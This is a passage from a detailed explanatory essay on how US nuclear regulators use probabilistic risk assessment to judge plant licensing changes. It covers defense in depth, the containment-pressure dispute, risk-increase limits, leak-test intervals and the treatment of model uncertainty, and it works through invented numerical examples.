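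A rationalist doesn't have to trust the PRA blindly, since the uncertainty includes whatever the model leaves out. But this approach depends on whether anyone can estimate that part. The ACRS suggested that regulators limit CDF, LERF and the uncertainty in LERF. A plant with too much uncertainty would need a better containment or a lower LERF. For uncertainties that a PRA can't quantify, the committee proposed setting the limit on the quantifiable ones low enough to leave room for the rest. This seems like the weakest part of the proposal, because good data on pump failures can make the calculated uncertainty small even if the analysts missed many accident sequences.

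The structuralist approach has also missed accidents. Engineers who designed and checked each system separately overlooked those that spread from one system to another. In one type, high-pressure reactor water breaks into low-pressure pipes that lead outside the containment. Analysts identified this sequence only once they had PRA, according to Sorensen and colleagues, who also thought that the structuralist approach had sometimes imposed excessive costs and that neither approach offered a reliable way to tell when a plant has enough defense in depth.

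As a compromise, they proposed keeping the structuralist view for the highest-level protections and using the rationalist view below that. They still expected the rationalist view to provide the strongest foundation in the long run, as PRA improved. Under the compromise, regulators would insist on a balance between preventing accidents and limiting their consequences, but the details within each layer would depend on the PRA and its uncertainties. Where the PRA left something out, regulators would use fixed requirements. For example, fire models at the time did not include smoke, so a plant might need barriers to stop smoke from spreading.

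The 2018 guide closely resembles this compromise. A licensee has to keep every layer effective and can't rely on risk results alone to show that it has done so. But the amount of redundancy within a layer depends on how often the plant is likely to need that layer and how bad a failure would be.

### The dispute over containment pressure

In 2011 the Commission had to decide how far one layer of defense may depend on another. The dispute concerned emergency pumps like those in the South Texas case, which draw hot water from inside the containment after a large pipe break. If the pressure at a pump's inlet is too close to the pressure at which the water boils, bubbles form and the pump may lose flow or stop working. The weight of the water above the pump helps keep the inlet pressure up, as does the pressure of the air and steam in the building, which rises during the accident. Some licensees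 wanted to count on that rise. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2004), an advocacy group, gave the example of Vermont Yankee, whose owner wanted to do this to run the plant at higher power.

A hypothetical example shows why more power creates the problem. The building is at 1.0 bar before the accident, and about 4 meters of water above the pump add 0.4 bar, for a total of 1.4 bar at the pump inlet. The pump needs the inlet pressure to be at least 0.6 bar above the water's boiling pressure. At the original power level, the water reaches 88°C during the accident and its boiling pressure is 0.65 bar, so that total is 0.75 bar above it. At higher power, the water reaches 95°C and its boiling pressure is 0.85 bar, so the same total is only 0.55 bar above it, which is less than the pump needs.

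Original power: 1.0 + 0.4 − 0.65 = 0.75 bar

Higher power: 1.0 + 0.4 − 0.85 = 0.55 bar

The pump now has too little pressure to work. If the accident raises the building's pressure to 1.5 bar, the second figure becomes 1.05 and the pump works again, but only as long as the containment stays tight. A large hole would let the pressure escape. The pump could then fail, the core could melt, and the radioactive material could leave through the same hole.

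This also changes the leak-test example. Suppose such a plant has an accident that requires the extra pressure once every 10,000 years on average, and the longer test interval raises the chance of a large hidden leak from 1 in 100 to 1.5 in 100. The change then adds 5 in 10 million per year to CDF, compared with almost nothing at most plants. In each of those additional accidents, the containment is already leaking when the core is damaged.

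In 1970, on the ACRS's advice, federal regulators adopted guidance against counting the extra pressure. They did not apply it to plants already licensed, and the NRC allowed exceptions over the years. By January 2011, 79 of the 104 operating reactors did not meet the 1970 position, according to the NRC's *Use of Containment Accident Pressure in Analyzing Emergency Core Cooling System* (2011), in which the staff asked the Commission to settle the matter. The ACRS had softened its position in 1997, when it accepted selective credit for small amounts of pressure. But larger power increases later led to requests for more credit, and by 2011 two applications were on hold.

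The ACRS called reliance on this pressure "a serious compromise of the independence of the prevention and mitigation functions". It wanted a licensee to show first that new equipment was impractical, and then that the added risk was small. The second step would require a plant-specific PRA covering fires, earthquakes and operator errors.

The NRC staff conceded that relying on the pressure could reduce defense in depth, because cooling the core would depend more heavily on the containment. They argued that no regulation requires the barriers to be independent, and that designers, builders and inspectors take great care to keep containments leak-tight. Corrosion had penetrated some steel liners, but the measured or calculated leaks were very small. The staff said they judge whether a licensee's proposal is safe, not whether the licensee could have met its goal another way. They saw no basis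 for demanding a PRA, since the licensees had not based their applications on risk.

The staff did have their own risk analysis for one type of boiling-water reactor, and it found a very small increase in risk. It assumed the plant would check for leaks once a month, and the ACRS pointed out that the analysis left out earthquakes, fires and operator actions that could affect the pressure. So it was decent evidence for plants that would notice a large leak quickly, but much weaker evidence for the rest.

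The Commission sided with the staff by four votes to one. In the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2011), Apostolakis, by then a commissioner, argued that the agency's definition of defense in depth requires successive measures but does not require them to be independent. The 1998 guide did list "Independence of barriers is not degraded" as an element, but he did not read "independence" in the strict mathematical sense. He considered a reasonable balance among the layers to be the essence of defense in depth, and added that reasonable people could disagree about whether this case preserved that balance.

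Chairman Gregory Jaczko dissented and supported the ACRS's approach. Commissioner William Magwood voted with the majority but thought the committee had identified real gaps. He noted that the NRC had never comprehensively assessed how older boiling-water reactor containments might leak after earthquakes, fires or operator errors, and recommended that it do so.

Both sides had cited the same guide, and at Apostolakis's suggestion the Commission ordered the staff to rewrite the guide's treatment of defense in depth in "precise language". The decision on containment pressure applied to new requests and did not require changes at plants that already had approval. The disagreement continued, and in February 2014 the NRC staff cited the decision in rejecting a further ACRS recommendation on how to analyze pump pressure.

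### Rewriting the guide

The staff published a first draft in May 2012, then postponed the revision until the Commission ruled on a broader proposal for managing risk, which it did in March 2016. The staff published a new draft in April 2017 and the final text in January 2018, almost seven years after the original order.

The new text largely follows the majority's view. It replaces the old line about independence with a requirement that the licensee maintain "multiple fission product barriers". The NRC describes complete independence as a goal that might not be achievable in every scenario, and gives reliance on containment pressure as an example. A licensee must still show that a change adds no new dependency that significantly increases the likelihood of barrier failure. The NRC's public glossary entry, *Defense in depth*, has a stricter definition, which calls for "multiple independent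 and redundant layers of defense".

The industry's main objection to the 2017 draft was that it called the seven items "factors", which the Nuclear Energy Institute thought "may be overly prescriptive". The institute pointed out that the Commission's 2016 ruling had advised against a formal, agency-wide definition of defense in depth or criteria for judging whether a plant has enough. It suggested "considerations" instead, and the NRC agreed and changed the word throughout.

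This was a small concession, because the NRC kept all seven items and still expects licensees to address each one. Southern Nuclear had asked for a more specific change. When a plant has one of two redundant systems out for repair, a single further failure can disable the function. Southern Nuclear said that some NRC reviewers had blocked longer repair times for this reason even when the calculated risk was acceptable, and it asked for a sentence ruling out that objection if the repair time met the risk criteria. The NRC declined, saying that this was too detailed for the guide and that the Commission might consider it too prescriptive. The guide now explains much better what a licensee should analyze, but reviewers still decide how much loss of redundancy is too much.

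### Safety margins

The guide spends about ten pages on defense in depth and less than one on safety margins. To keep sufficient safety margins, the plant must meet the relevant engineering codes and standards, or alternatives that the NRC has approved. It must also meet the limits that its licensing basis sets for the results of safety analyses. If the licensee wants to revise one of those limits, the new one must leave enough margin for uncertainty in the analysis and the data. Licensees may also use equivalent guidelines.

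The containment in the earlier example has a calculated accident pressure of 3 bar and a strength of 6 bar. Suppose the licensing basis limits the calculated pressure to 4 bar, and the licensee wants a power increase that would raise that pressure to 3.6 bar. (These figures are also invented.) The distance to the limit would shrink from 1 bar to 0.4 bar, but the change would meet the second condition because 3.6 bar is still below the limit. The 2 bar between the limit and the failure point would not change.

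Now suppose the new calculation gives 4.2 bar, and the licensee asks to raise the limit to 4.8. It estimates that the true pressure could be 10% higher than calculated and the building 15% weaker than expected:

Highest plausible pressure: 4.2 × 1.10 = 4.6 bar

Lowest plausible strength: 6 × 0.85 = 5.1 bar

The pressure stays below the new limit, which is 0.3 bar below the strength of the weakest plausible building. The guide doesn't say whether 0.3 bar is enough, or how confident the licensee has to be in the 10% and the 15%. The NRC's design criterion for containment strength is no more specific, since it requires the building to withstand the calculated pressure "with sufficient margin".

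When the limits stay the same, the third principle adds little to the requirement to comply with the regulations and the license. A licensee can use up most of the distance to a limit and still pass. The loss may not change the PRA's results either, because a simple model treats the containment as intact below a certain pressure and failed above it. In the first case here, 60% of the distance to the limit could disappear without changing the calculated LERF.

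## Calculating the increase in risk and comparing it with the limits

The fourth principle allows only a small increase in risk, so the licensee has to calculate the increase and compare it with numerical limits. The licensee runs the PRA once for the current plant and once for the plant with the change, then subtracts the first result from the second.

### Running the model twice

The first run should represent the plant as it really operates, including earlier changes to its licensing basis and any safety measures the licensee has taken voluntarily. For the second run, the analyst identifies the inputs the change would affect, such as the failure rate of a pump, the hours it spends out of service, or the chance of an operator error. If nothing in the model corresponds to the change, the analyst has to extend the model or judge the effect qualitatively.

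Suppose the plant in the earlier blackout example wants to overhaul its two diesel generators less often. The analyst expects this to raise the chance of losing both from 0.002 to 0.0024. (These figures are invented.) The other two factors, the frequency of grid failures and the chance that the operators fail to find power elsewhere, stay the same:

Before: 0.03 per year × 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.0000060 per year

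After: 0.03 per year × 0.0024 × 0.1 = 0.0000072 per year

This sequence becomes more frequent by 1.2 in a million per year. The generators also matter in other sequences, such as a fire that cuts the plant off from the grid. If those add another 0.5 in a million, ΔCDF is 1.7 in a million per year. If 4% of the additional accidents lead to a large early release, ΔLERF is 6.8 in 100 million per year.

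Subtracting removes some errors. If the analysts have overestimated the risk from floods, and the generators don't affect that risk, the same error appears in both runs and cancels out. But an error remains if it is in a number that the model multiplies by the one being changed. If the grid fails twice as often as the model assumes, the true increase from the blackout sequence is twice the calculated one.

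The NRC intends the limits to apply to the total increase from all hazards, including fires, floods and earthquakes, and from all operating states, including shutdown. For example, a change might add 5 in 10 million per year to the CDF through equipment failures, 4 in 10 million through fires and 3 in 10 million through earthquakes. Each increase is below the first limit, but their total of 1.2 in a million is above it. Many PRAs cover only some of these hazards, and the licensee then has to show that the missing ones would not change the outcome.

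The licensee compares the mean result with the limits. The mean is the average of the possible values, each weighted by how likely the analyst thinks it is. If a pump's failure probability is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 9 in 1,000, the mean is 5 in 1,000.

### The limits

The NRC states the limits as frequencies per reactor per year, written in powers of ten, where 10⁻⁶ is one in a million and 10⁻⁵ is one in 100,000.

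| | Region III: very small | Region II: small | Region I: not normally considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ΔCDF | below 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | above 10⁻⁵ |
| Condition on total CDF | no calculation required | below 10⁻⁴ | |
| ΔLERF | below 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | above 10⁻⁶ |
| Condition on total LERF | no calculation required | below 10⁻⁵ | |

A change has to satisfy the limits for both CDF and LERF. The generator request falls in Region II for CDF and Region III for LERF, so the licensee would have to show that the plant's total CDF is below 10⁻⁴. A change that clearly lowers CDF or LERF satisfies the limits for that measure, usually without a detailed calculation.

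The LERF limits are a tenth of the CDF limits, so LERF is the tighter constraint when more than one in ten of the additional accidents would cause a large early release. If the proportion in the generator example were 70% instead of 4%, ΔLERF would be 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is in Region I, even though ΔCDF would still be in Region II.

The LERF limit doesn't work during some shutdowns, when workers have opened the containment and it can't hold in radioactive material. For those periods, the NRC suggests a stricter limit of 10⁻⁵ on the total CDF. This is the limit that normally applies to LERF, and it makes sense here because every core-damage accident could release radioactive material directly.

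In Region III, the NRC will consider a request even if nobody has calculated the plant's total risk. If the plant seems to be well above 10⁻⁴ for CDF or 10⁻⁵ for LERF, however, the NRC wants it to concentrate on reducing its risk, and the licensee may have to explain why it shouldn't. The signs could be a partial analysis whose result already exceeds the figure, a weakness that engineers have found by other means, or a worrying operating history.

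A plant with a CDF of 3 × 10⁻⁴ might ask for an increase of 5 × 10⁻⁷. This would add less than 0.2% to the plant's risk, so the size of the increase is a poor reason to refuse. The existing risk is a much bigger problem, and the request at least gives the NRC an occasion to ask about it. But the NRC has not defined how far above the limit a plant must be before it asks, and a licensee that hasn't calculated the plant's total CDF might not know that it exceeds the limit.

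### How the totals relate to the safety goals

The limits on total risk, 10⁻⁴ for CDF and 10⁻⁵ for LERF, stand in for the Commission's 1986 safety goals. An appendix to the NRC's *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure* (December 2007) checks whether a plant at these limits would meet the goals. The study was research and did not set out staff policy.

The goal for early deaths is 0.1% of the risk from other accidents. Comparing it with the LERF limit takes one more number, the chance that an average person living within a mile of the plant would die soon after a large early release. The study uses 3%:

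Goal: 5 × 10⁻⁴ per year × 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year

Risk at the LERF limit: 10⁻⁵ per year × 0.03 = 3 × 10⁻⁷ per year

A plant at the limit would therefore meet the goal, with a margin of a little under two. For cancer, the study takes the ordinary death rate as 1 in 500 per year and looks at people within ten miles. It puts their chance of dying of cancer because of a core-damage accident at 0.4%:

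Goal: 2 × 10⁻³ per year × 0.001 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year

Risk at the CDF limit: 10⁻⁴ per year × 0.004 = 4 × 10⁻⁷ per year

The margin is a factor of five. The true margin is probably larger, because the calculation assumes that the containment is open in every core-damage accident and uses 0.4%, which comes from the pessimistic end of a very uncertain range.

Both percentages come from a 1990 risk study of Surry, a plant in Virginia, and are the highest it found for accidents starting with failures inside the plant. The early-death comparison looks more fragile because its margin is much smaller. If the weather or where people live raised the chance of early death to 6% at another site, a plant at the LERF limit would exceed the goal.

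The arithmetic shows that the two limits are low enough to meet the goals, but not why the NRC chose these particular figures. With the same percentages, a LERF of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ and a CDF of 5 × 10⁻⁴ would just meet the goals, and the limits are round numbers below those values.

The appendix also doesn't cover how large an increase should be allowed. The guide sets the top of Region II at a tenth of the total limit, and the top of Region III at a hundredth. With the Surry percentages, an increase of 10⁻⁶ in LERF, the most that Region II allows, adds 3 × 10⁻⁸ per year to a nearby person's risk of early death, or 6% of the goal. The largest increase in Region III adds 0.6%. For CDF and cancer deaths, the corresponding figures are 2% and 0.2%. A single change of this size probably matters little to anyone living nearby, though a plant can make many changes.

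The goals concern the risk to an average individual, so the calculation divides expected deaths by the number of people in the area. A plant beside a town and a plant beside a few farms can have the same result, although an accident at the first would kill many more people. The calculation also leaves out land contamination. The NRC study considered whether its safety level would also protect the environment, but reached no conclusion.

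### The leak test with industry data

Plants originally ran the containment leak test about three times in ten years. In 1995 the NRC allowed plants with good results to test once in ten years, and from about 2001 many licensees asked for a one-time extension to fifteen years. To support making the fifteen-year interval permanent, Gisclon (2008) set out a method in *Risk Impact Assessment of Extended Integrated Leak Rate Testing Intervals*, written for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research organization.

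The method starts with the chance that a containment has a large leak that only this test would reveal. Industry surveys covered 217 tests, and none found such a leak. That doesn't make the chance zero, so Gisclon used a standard statistical formula, known as the Jeffreys prior, that adds half a failure to the count and one to the number of tests:

(0 + 0.5) ÷ (217 + 1) = 0.0023

This is about 1 in 440, but the figure depends on what counts as a large leak. Plants have an allowable leak rate, usually between 0.1% and 1% of the containment's air per day. The method is clearly cautious on this point, because Gisclon treated a leak of 100 times the allowable rate as a large early release. A leak would have to be 600 to 6,000 times the allowable rate to replace all the air in the building within four hours, which is closer to the usual definition. The largest measured leak in the records was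 21 times the allowable rate, and a separate test of one part of the containment had found it.

The count of zero failures involved more judgment. The first survey had reported 23 failures in 144 tests, and Gisclon reviewed and excluded all of them. In 14 cases, the plant had failed only because it added leaks found in local tests of valves and seals to the total. Others came from leaking steam generators, which operators would notice during startup, or from mistakes in setting up the test.

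A few leaks in the wider records had no measured size, including one through two holes drilled in a containment's steel liner. Gisclon inferred from the descriptions that these leaks were not large, but acknowledged that this was unproven. If one of them counted as large, the probability would be 1.5 ÷ 218, or 0.0069, three times as high.

Next, the analyst adjusts for the test interval. A leak can start at any time between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. With three tests in ten years, the method takes this as 18 months. With one test in ten years it is 60 months, and with one in fifteen it is 90. The chance of a hidden leak at the time of an accident rises in proportion:

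Ten-year interval: 60 ÷ 18 = 3.33 times the original probability

Fifteen-year interval: 90 ÷ 18 = 5 times the original probability

An earlier EPRI study calculated that making the test interval 3.33 times longer would raise the overall chance of a leak by about 10%, because the full test finds only 3% of all leaks. It then raised the risk from that 3% of leaks by 10%, when it should have multiplied it by 3.33. The corrected radiation dose to the public was three times as high as the earlier estimate, but still only about 0.1% of the dose expected from all accidents at the plant.

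Finally, the analyst multiplies the probability by the CDF. Some core-damage accidents don't belong in this calculation. If the accident bypasses the containment, there is already a large early release and a leak makes no difference to LERF. In others, water sprays would wash enough radioactive material out of the air to prevent one. The licensee may leave both kinds out if it can justify doing so. Suppose the remaining accidents have a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year:

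| Test schedule | Chance of a large hidden leak | LERF from such leaks, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Three in ten years | 0.0023 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| One in ten years | 0.0077 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| One in fifteen years | 0.0115 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

### Which change to measure

The calculated increase in risk depends on the baseline. Measured from the original schedule of three tests in ten years, the fifteen-year interval adds 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per year to LERF, which is in Region II. Measured from the ten-year interval that the plant uses today, it adds 7.7 × 10⁻⁸ per year, which is in Region III. The plant, the containment, the future test schedule and the risk after the change are the same in both cases.

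The choice of baseline matters for a fairly wide range of plants. Using the same probabilities, it determines the region whenever the relevant CDF is between about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. With either baseline, the increase is very small below that range and falls in Region II or higher above it.

There is a reasonable case for each baseline. Under the NRC guide, a licensee should calculate the effect of the proposed change, using a PRA that reflects changes the plant has already made. On a plain reading, that makes the ten-year interval the baseline. But a licensee that always measures from its latest position can relax a requirement in steps. Here, going from the original schedule to ten years adds 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ and going from ten to fifteen adds 7.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the second step looks very small but the total does not. Gisclon's method uses the original schedule, which seems the better choice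 for a requirement that the NRC has already relaxed once.

The stricter baseline adds only a modest burden. In Region II the licensee has to show that the plant's total LERF is below 10⁻⁵, but the change is still eligible for approval. To reach Region I by this route, a plant would need a relevant CDF of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, which is already above the limit for total CDF.

Gisclon applied the method to two plants, Vogtle in Georgia and Columbia in Washington State. LERF increased by less than 10⁻⁷ at one plant. At the other it increased by between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, but the plant's total LERF was well under the limit. EPRI concluded that the risk was probably small across the industry, but recommended that each plant do its own calculation in case some were unusual. It also considered it necessary to continue inspections and local leak tests.

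The method also measures the chance that the containment fails if the core is damaged. If all the core-damage accidents in the example are counted, moving from the original schedule to fifteen years raises this chance by 0.92 percentage points (1.15% minus 0.23%). Gisclon treated an increase of up to 1.5 points as small. The NRC had accepted increases of up to 1.1 points in earlier requests for a single longer interval, and had approved a total chance of 10% for some new reactor designs.

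This figure is useful because it doesn't depend on how often the core is damaged. A plant with a CDF of 10⁻⁷ could have a badly leaking containment and still pass the LERF test. The second measure would show the weakened containment, so it provides some evidence about defense in depth. But the 1.5-point threshold has a weaker basis than the LERF limits, because Gisclon took it largely from what the NRC had approved before.

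The NRC has since allowed fifteen-year intervals at individual plants. *Monticello Nuclear Generating Plant*, an NRC license amendment for a reactor in Minnesota, extended the interval from ten years to fifteen, as requested in a February 2016 application. The NRC approved the same change for the two Brunswick reactors in North Carolina, whose operator had applied in February 2019. Brunswick was among the plants where corrosion had damaged steel in the containment. EPRI's method covers corrosion in a separate calculation, because a longer interval gives the steel more time to rust through.

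Brunswick's amendment also extended the longest interval between local leak tests of its isolation valves, from 60 months to 75. Gisclon could exclude many past leaks because the local test schedule was not changing, so those tests would still find them. When a plant relaxes both kinds of test, a leaking valve can also stay hidden for longer, on average 37.5 months instead of 30, and the analysis has to include that effect separately.

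### Blurred and firm boundaries

The regions have exact numerical boundaries, but the NRC describes them as "intentionally blurry". The shading in its charts gets darker toward the boundaries to show that the staff and their managers will examine requests more closely there. They will probably ask more questions about a request with a ΔCDF of 9 × 10⁻⁷ than about one with a ΔCDF of 10⁻⁸, even though both are in Region III.

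One reason is that a PRA isn't precise enough to distinguish between results close to a limit. For example, it groups pipe breaks of different sizes together and treats them all like the worst in the group. Such simplifications can raise or lower the result. If one plant calculates a ΔCDF of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ and another 1.05 × 10⁻⁶, nobody can say with confidence that the second change is riskier.

The other reason is that the NRC wants to keep its discretion. The limits are guidelines and do not define what the law requires. The NRC wrote in its instructions to reviewers, *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2002), that risk analysis "will inform, but it will not determine regulatory decisions."

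A licensee can therefore argue that the NRC should treat a request as if it were in a lower region. Suppose a licensee calculates a ΔCDF of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, just inside Region I. It might show that 3 × 10⁻⁶ of this comes from assuming that any fire in a certain room destroys everything in it, when most fires there would damage only one cabinet. Or it might point to a benefit that the model leaves out. The NRC could then review the request under the Region II guidelines.

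The same reasoning can count against the licensee. For instance, the change might give operators more to do in an emergency without affecting the calculated number. If the plant offers a compensatory measure to reduce the risk, it has to include that measure in the PRA so that reviewers can see how much it helps.

The boundaries become firm when licensees approve their own changes. Under some programs, the NRC approves a process in advance and the plant then makes individual decisions within it. If the calculated risk exceeds a limit, the licensee may not treat the guideline as met, however good its explanation. It can still send the case to the NRC with more information for ordinary review. A plant with a ΔCDF of 1.05 × 10⁻⁶ and a limit of 10⁻⁶ would need the NRC's approval before making the change, although the NRC might well decide that the excess is meaningless.

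This difference is sensible because an approximate limit works only if someone with no stake in the outcome decides the close cases. The licensee saves money when a change goes ahead. It can nearly always find a cautious assumption in its model to justify a slightly high result, but it has less reason to look for optimistic assumptions. A firm limit also gives inspectors something definite to check afterwards.

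But a firm limit doesn't constrain the choices that go into the calculation. An analyst who gets 1.05 × 10⁻⁶ against a limit of 10⁻⁶ can refine only the pessimistic parts of the model until the result is 9.8 × 10⁻⁷. In the leak-test example, the plant could get under a firm limit of 10⁻⁷ by measuring the increase from the ten-year interval. So a process for self-approval has to set the baseline and the scope of the model as well as the limit.

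The limit in the proposed paragraph 50.59(e) would likewise not be firm until its guidance gave both a figure for a "very small" increase and the rules for calculating that increase.

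## Judging how far the calculated risk can be trusted

A calculated ΔCDF is only as reliable as the PRA that produced it, so NRC reviewers examine both. They ask whether the PRA is good enough for the particular request, how uncertain its result is, and whether other reasonable assumptions would move the change into a different region.

### What makes a PRA acceptable

The NRC considers four aspects of a model. Its scope is the range of hazards and operating states it covers. Its level of detail must be fine enough to show the effect of the change. Its technical elements are the separate analyses that make up a PRA, and analysts must do them correctly and by accepted methods. The model must also represent the plant as it is now built and run.

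The NRC requires a better PRA when the licensee relies more heavily on the calculated risk, so the same PRA can be good enough for one request and too crude for another. It accepts a less rigorous PRA when the case rests mostly on traditional engineering, or when the change lowers risk or raises it only very slightly. This is a little circular, since the licensee may be using the same PRA to show that the increase is very small.

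Since 2004, Commission policy has limited what a licensee may leave out of its risk analysis. If the risk from a hazard would affect the decision, and the NRC has endorsed a standard for modeling that hazard, the licensee needs a PRA that meets the standard. Standards for modeling risk during shutdown were still under development when the NRC revised its guide in 2018.

The NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (Regulatory Guide 1.200), a companion document, describes one way to show that a plant's basic model is acceptable. It endorses, with some exceptions, a standard written by two engineering societies. The standard sets requirements for each part of the analysis at increasing levels of detail and realism. For most requests, the NRC expects the level that represents current good practice to be enough.

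Peer reviewers then check the model against the standard. They follow Nuclear Energy Institute guidance that the NRC has endorsed, according to the agency's *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1395* (2022), a draft of the next revision. When the NRC (2020) announced the current revision, it said this approach would remove the need for its staff to review the base PRA in depth. The staff can instead concentrate on key assumptions and the problems the peer reviewers found.

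The PRA of the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland has more than 200 initiating events, millions of event sequences and over 10,000 pages of documentation (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018, *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*). No regulator could recheck a model of that size for every request, so the NRC wants help from peer reviewers. But a successful peer review mainly shows that the analysts followed good practice. If good practice overlooks some type of accident, the reviewers will probably overlook it too.

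### Parameters, models and omissions

The NRC distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. The first, parameter uncertainty, concerns the numbers in the model, such as how often a pump fails to start. The analyst assigns probabilities to the possible values of each uncertain number. Software combines these into a probability distribution for the core damage frequency, and the licensee compares the mean of that distribution with the limits.

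The NRC says it uses means because it developed the limits with them in mind. Means also have practical advantages. The mean risks from fires, floods and equipment failures add up to the mean total, which isn't generally true of medians. A mean also gives weight to unlikely but bad possibilities that may not affect the median.

Calculating the mean takes some care when several components share one uncertain number. Suppose a plant has two pumps of the same type and needs at least one of them. As in the earlier example, their failure probability is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 9 in 1,000, with a mean of 5 in 1,000. Multiplying the two means gives the apparent chance that both pumps fail:

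0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025

This is too low. Because the pumps are of the same type, either both have the low failure probability or both have the high one. The analyst has to calculate the two cases separately and then average them:

Low: 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

High: 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081

Mean: (0.000001 + 0.000081) ÷ 2 = 0.000041

The correct mean is 64% higher than the first answer. With three such pumps it would be almost three times as high. The mean rises only because the analyst's uncertainty applies to both pumps at once. This differs from common-cause failure, because the example treats the pumps as failing independently in each case. Stan Kaplan and Apostolakis, who later became a commissioner, described this pitfall in a paper that the NRC cites. A licensee can ignore the effect if it shows that most of the important accident sequences don't contain several events whose probabilities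 depend on the same estimate.

A small mean can still include a chance of a much larger increase in risk. For example, an analyst might be 95% sure that a change adds 10⁻⁷ per year to the CDF, but see a 5% chance that it adds 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. The mean is about 8 × 10⁻⁷, which is in Region III, but the larger increase would be in Region I. The guide has no separate limit for that possibility, so a reviewer has to notice it.

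Model uncertainty arises where experts disagree about how to represent something. The NRC's examples include human performance, common-cause failures, and the behavior of reactor coolant pump seals that lose their cooling. Sometimes analysts can give each competing model a probability, as they do for earthquakes. More often they choose one, preferably a "consensus model" that experts have published, reviewed and widely adopted. Using a consensus model makes results easier to compare across plants, but an error in it affects every plant that uses it.

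Completeness uncertainty arises partly because a plant may not have applied existing methods, such as those for modeling shutdown and various external hazards. It also arises because there is no method for assessing some influences on risk. The NRC acknowledges in the guide, for example, that the influence of organizational performance on risk "cannot now be explicitly assessed."

That is a large omission, because two plants with the same equipment and failure records could get identical PRA results even if managers at one of them put off repairs and workers there are afraid to report problems. Bad management will eventually show up in the failure data, but only after equipment has started to fail. For example, the risk estimate that the NRC used for the Davis-Besse plant in 2001 did not reflect how badly the operator had neglected corrosion on the reactor vessel.

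### Testing the result

Nobody can average over every possible model, so the licensee has to test whether its conclusion depends on questionable modeling choices. It does this with sensitivity studies, in which an analyst changes an assumption and runs the model again. The NRC is most interested in alternative assumptions that would make the result worse, particularly in the parts of the model that the proposed licensing change affects.

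In the earlier generator example, ΔCDF was 1.7 in a million per year, of which 1.2 came from the blackout sequence. The blackout figure is based on operators failing to find power elsewhere one time in ten. If they fail three times in ten, the blackout part triples and ΔCDF becomes 4.1 in a million, which is still in Region II. But if the grid also fails three times as often as the model assumes, ΔCDF becomes 11.3 in a million, which is in Region I. A licensee that varies only one assumption at a time would miss this combined effect.

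The NRC expects licensees to test only reasonable alternatives, meaning those that are "broadly accepted within the technical community" and have at least as sound a basis as the original assumption. This limits argument over far-fetched cases, but it also means that a licensee needn't test a concern that only a few engineers share, even if they are right. If the result fails under a reasonable alternative, the licensee can look for a compensatory measure or monitor the doubtful point more closely.

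A bounding analysis replaces a detailed estimate with a deliberately pessimistic one. South Texas did this when it assumed core damage for every doubtful pipe break. The same approach can deal with a gap in the model. Suppose a plant has no fire PRA and wants to test a valve less often, which would raise the valve's chance of failing by 0.002. If serious fires in the relevant rooms occur once in 10,000 years, the analyst can assume that every one of them leads to core damage whenever the valve fails:

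0.0001 per year × 0.002 = 0.0000002 per year

Fires then add at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per year to ΔCDF, provided that the fire frequency is right and a fire doesn't itself damage the valve. If the other hazards add only 10⁻⁷, the plant doesn't need a more detailed fire analysis. If they add 9 × 10⁻⁷, the total could be just over the Region III limit, so the plant needs a better estimate of the fire risk.

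A licensee can also design the change to avoid what the model omits. A plant whose PRA doesn't cover shutdown could ask for a longer generator repair time that applies only while the reactor is running, and keep the old limit during shutdown. This is often the most convincing answer because nobody has to estimate the missing risk, but it works only for gaps the licensee knows about.

### The Union of Concerned Scientists against the ACRS

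In August 2000 the Union of Concerned Scientists published a detailed critique of the risk studies that plants had sent to the NRC in the early 1990s. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies: Failing the Grade* (Lochbaum, 2000) argued that the studies rested on unrealistic assumptions and that the NRC should stop using them to relax requirements.

Lochbaum objected that the studies assumed plants always obeyed the rules, although the industry reported more than a thousand violations a year. They also assumed that plants had no design errors, although an NRC office had counted 3,540 between 1985 and 1994. They used constant failure rates, as if equipment did not wear out, and they treated the reactor vessel as unbreakable. They underestimated human error and covered only damage to the core, leaving out the pools where plants store spent fuel.

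His strongest evidence on design errors came from the NRC. At a meeting in January 1999, the agency's chairman asked its research director, Ashok Thadani, how risk assessments dealt with such errors. Thadani replied that they didn't, and called this a recognized weakness. He said probability was the wrong tool because a plant either has a design error or doesn't. That seems mistaken, because an analyst who doesn't know whether a plant has a serious error could still estimate the chance from how often inspectors find one at other plants.

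Lochbaum cited a national laboratory's study of 20 operating events. Human performance accounted for over 90% of the importance of those events on average, but for only 5% to 8% of the risk in PRAs. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the researchers looked at cases where something had already gone wrong. A more damaging example was a study of the spent fuel pool at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. Analysts assumed that workers would respond as soon as the water reached 125°F, and kept the assumption after engineers pointed out that the workers had no instrument to measure the temperature. By Lochbaum's account, this made the calculated probability at least ten times too low.

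Lochbaum also compared plants that should have had similar results. Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas share a standardized design. At Callaway, the most likely cause of core damage was a burst pipe that flooded an equipment room called Room 3101. The same flood at Wolf Creek was supposedly ten times less likely to damage the core. At Watts Bar in Tennessee, the owner first calculated a CDF of 1 in 3,030 per year (3.3 × 10⁻⁴) and later revised it to 1 in 12,500 (8 × 10⁻⁵). The revision took the plant from above the guide's limit on total CDF for Region II changes to below it. Lochbaum attributed the improvement to adjustments on paper.

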